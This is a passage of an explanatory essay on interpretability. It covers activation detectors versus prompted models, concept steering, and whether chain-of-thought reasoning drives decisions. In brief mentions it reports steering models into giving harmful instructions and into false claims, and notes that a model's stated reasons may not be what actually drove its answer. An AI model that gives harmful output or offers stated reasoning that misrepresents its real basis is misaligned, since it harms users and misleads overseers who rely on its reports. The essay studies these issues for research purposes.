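It then takes the directions along which M is largest. Averaging the gradients themselves could miss these directions, because opposite effects cancel. For example, the vector might have one number for insulting words and another for message length. Among strangers, insulting words raise the harassment prediction, giving the gradient (2, 0.1). Among friends they lower it, giving (−2, 0.1). The average gradient is (0, 0.1), which wrongly suggests that only length matters. The average grid has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0.01), so its largest direction is (1, 0), the one for insulting words.

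The same example shows a limit of the method as a means of control. Adding the direction (1, 0) would raise the harassment prediction among strangers but lower it among friends.

Beaglehole and colleagues compared their detectors with language models prompted to detect the concept. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.3-70B on three benchmarks. An F1 score is high only if a detector finds most positive cases and raises few false alarms.

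| Benchmark | Best detector from the activations | Asking Llama-3.3-70B | Asking GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 0.754 | 0.588 | 0.544 |
| Harmful requests | 0.850 | 0.426 | 0.127 |
| Untruthful answers | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.899 |

The detectors did much better on the first two benchmarks, so Llama's activations contain information that a simple question does not bring out. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the detectors learned from labelled examples. For a fuzzy concept like toxicity, those examples show where the labellers drew the line, which a prompted model has to guess. A model built for the toxicity benchmark scored 0.772, slightly higher than any of the new detectors.

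Some of the gains did not require nonlinear predictors, since the best toxicity detector combined several layers using only linear methods. On a test of made-up answers, an ordinary linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.927, close to the best score of 0.939. All the activation-based detectors did worse when the researchers reused directions learned from question answering to detect a wider range of made-up content. The best score was 0.721, and the same kind of linear probe scored only 0.244. Combining layers therefore helped most on the harder task, but the drop for every method suggests that the directions depended partly on the original setting.

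In their steering experiments, Beaglehole and colleagues learned a direction from product reviews rated from 1 to 5, then used it to steer models that were reviewing 100 ordinary items. Changing the steering strength moved the average rating through intermediate values as well as to the extremes. This is good evidence that a single direction can control a graded concept, at least for how favourable a review is.

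But successful steering can make a model less accurate. When the researchers asked about the American football player Cam Newton and steered towards Isaac Newton, the model described Cam Newton as an English mathematician who lived from 1646 to 1727. They also steered models to give harmful instructions. An explicit control makes it easier to move a model towards good or bad behaviour, so its effect on reliability depends on who uses it and how.

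One of the researchers, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting cannot. AxBench did not test the method and mostly used concepts that are easy to request in words, so its results do not directly conflict with his claim.

### Written reasoning

The most readable kind of explicit representation is the chain of reasoning that many language models write before they answer. A harassment filter might write, "These are old friends and the insult is a joke, so the message is acceptable." A reviewer could then spot a mistake about the friendship.

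Wentworth's renaming argument applies differently to language models. A causal model never reads the label "rain", but a language model reads the words in its own reasoning, so changing them can change its answer. This is useful when someone replaces "old friends" with "strangers" and the filter changes its decision. But the answer can also change when it shouldn't. d'Avila Garcez cites a study in which changing only the names in a problem dramatically affected how well models reasoned.

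A stated reason may have little influence on the decision. A researcher can test its influence by editing the reason and letting the model continue. If the filter still allows the message after the researcher edits its reasoning to describe the sender as a threatening stranger, the decision probably depended on something else.

d'Avila Garcez argues that written reasoning is a matter of trial and error, and that a model may solve one problem and fail at a very similar one. He prefers formal rules because people can work out what would follow from a change without running the system. This advantage is real for rules with exact terms. A formal rule about friendship still needs some way to decide who is a friend, and written reasoning can at least describe the details that make a case unusual.

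### Which steps hold for which kind of explicitness

Whether the argument works depends on the kind of explicit representation as well as the concept:

| Kind of explicitness | Can people inspect it? | Does inspection reveal its meaning? | Does behaviour depend on it? | Can people correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule that a program follows | Yes | Yes, if its terms are exact | Yes, by design | Yes, but the new rule may also fit the concept badly |
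| Rule extracted from a network | Yes | Yes, if its terms are exact | Only as far as it matches the network | Only if the change carries over to the network or the rule replaces it |
| Named concept score | Yes | Partly, because other information can leak in | Yes, if the answer has no other route | Yes for one input, if the concept is on the list |
| Learned direction | With special tools | Only through tests on varied cases | Sometimes, so it needs an intervention | Sometimes, with possible side effects |
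| SAE latent | With special tools | Sometimes, but the label may be wrong | Sometimes, so it needs an intervention | Sometimes, if a suitable latent exists |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Usually, though words can be vague | Not necessarily | Only if the model uses the edited text |

A written rule can satisfy all four steps for a concept with an exact definition. For example, a program that rejects payments above a fixed limit is easy to inspect, and changing the limit changes what it does. None of these representations satisfies all four steps as easily for harassment. The written rule controls the filter but fits the concept badly. A learned direction may fit better, but people can find out what it tracks only by testing it on cases such as friendly insults and polite threats.
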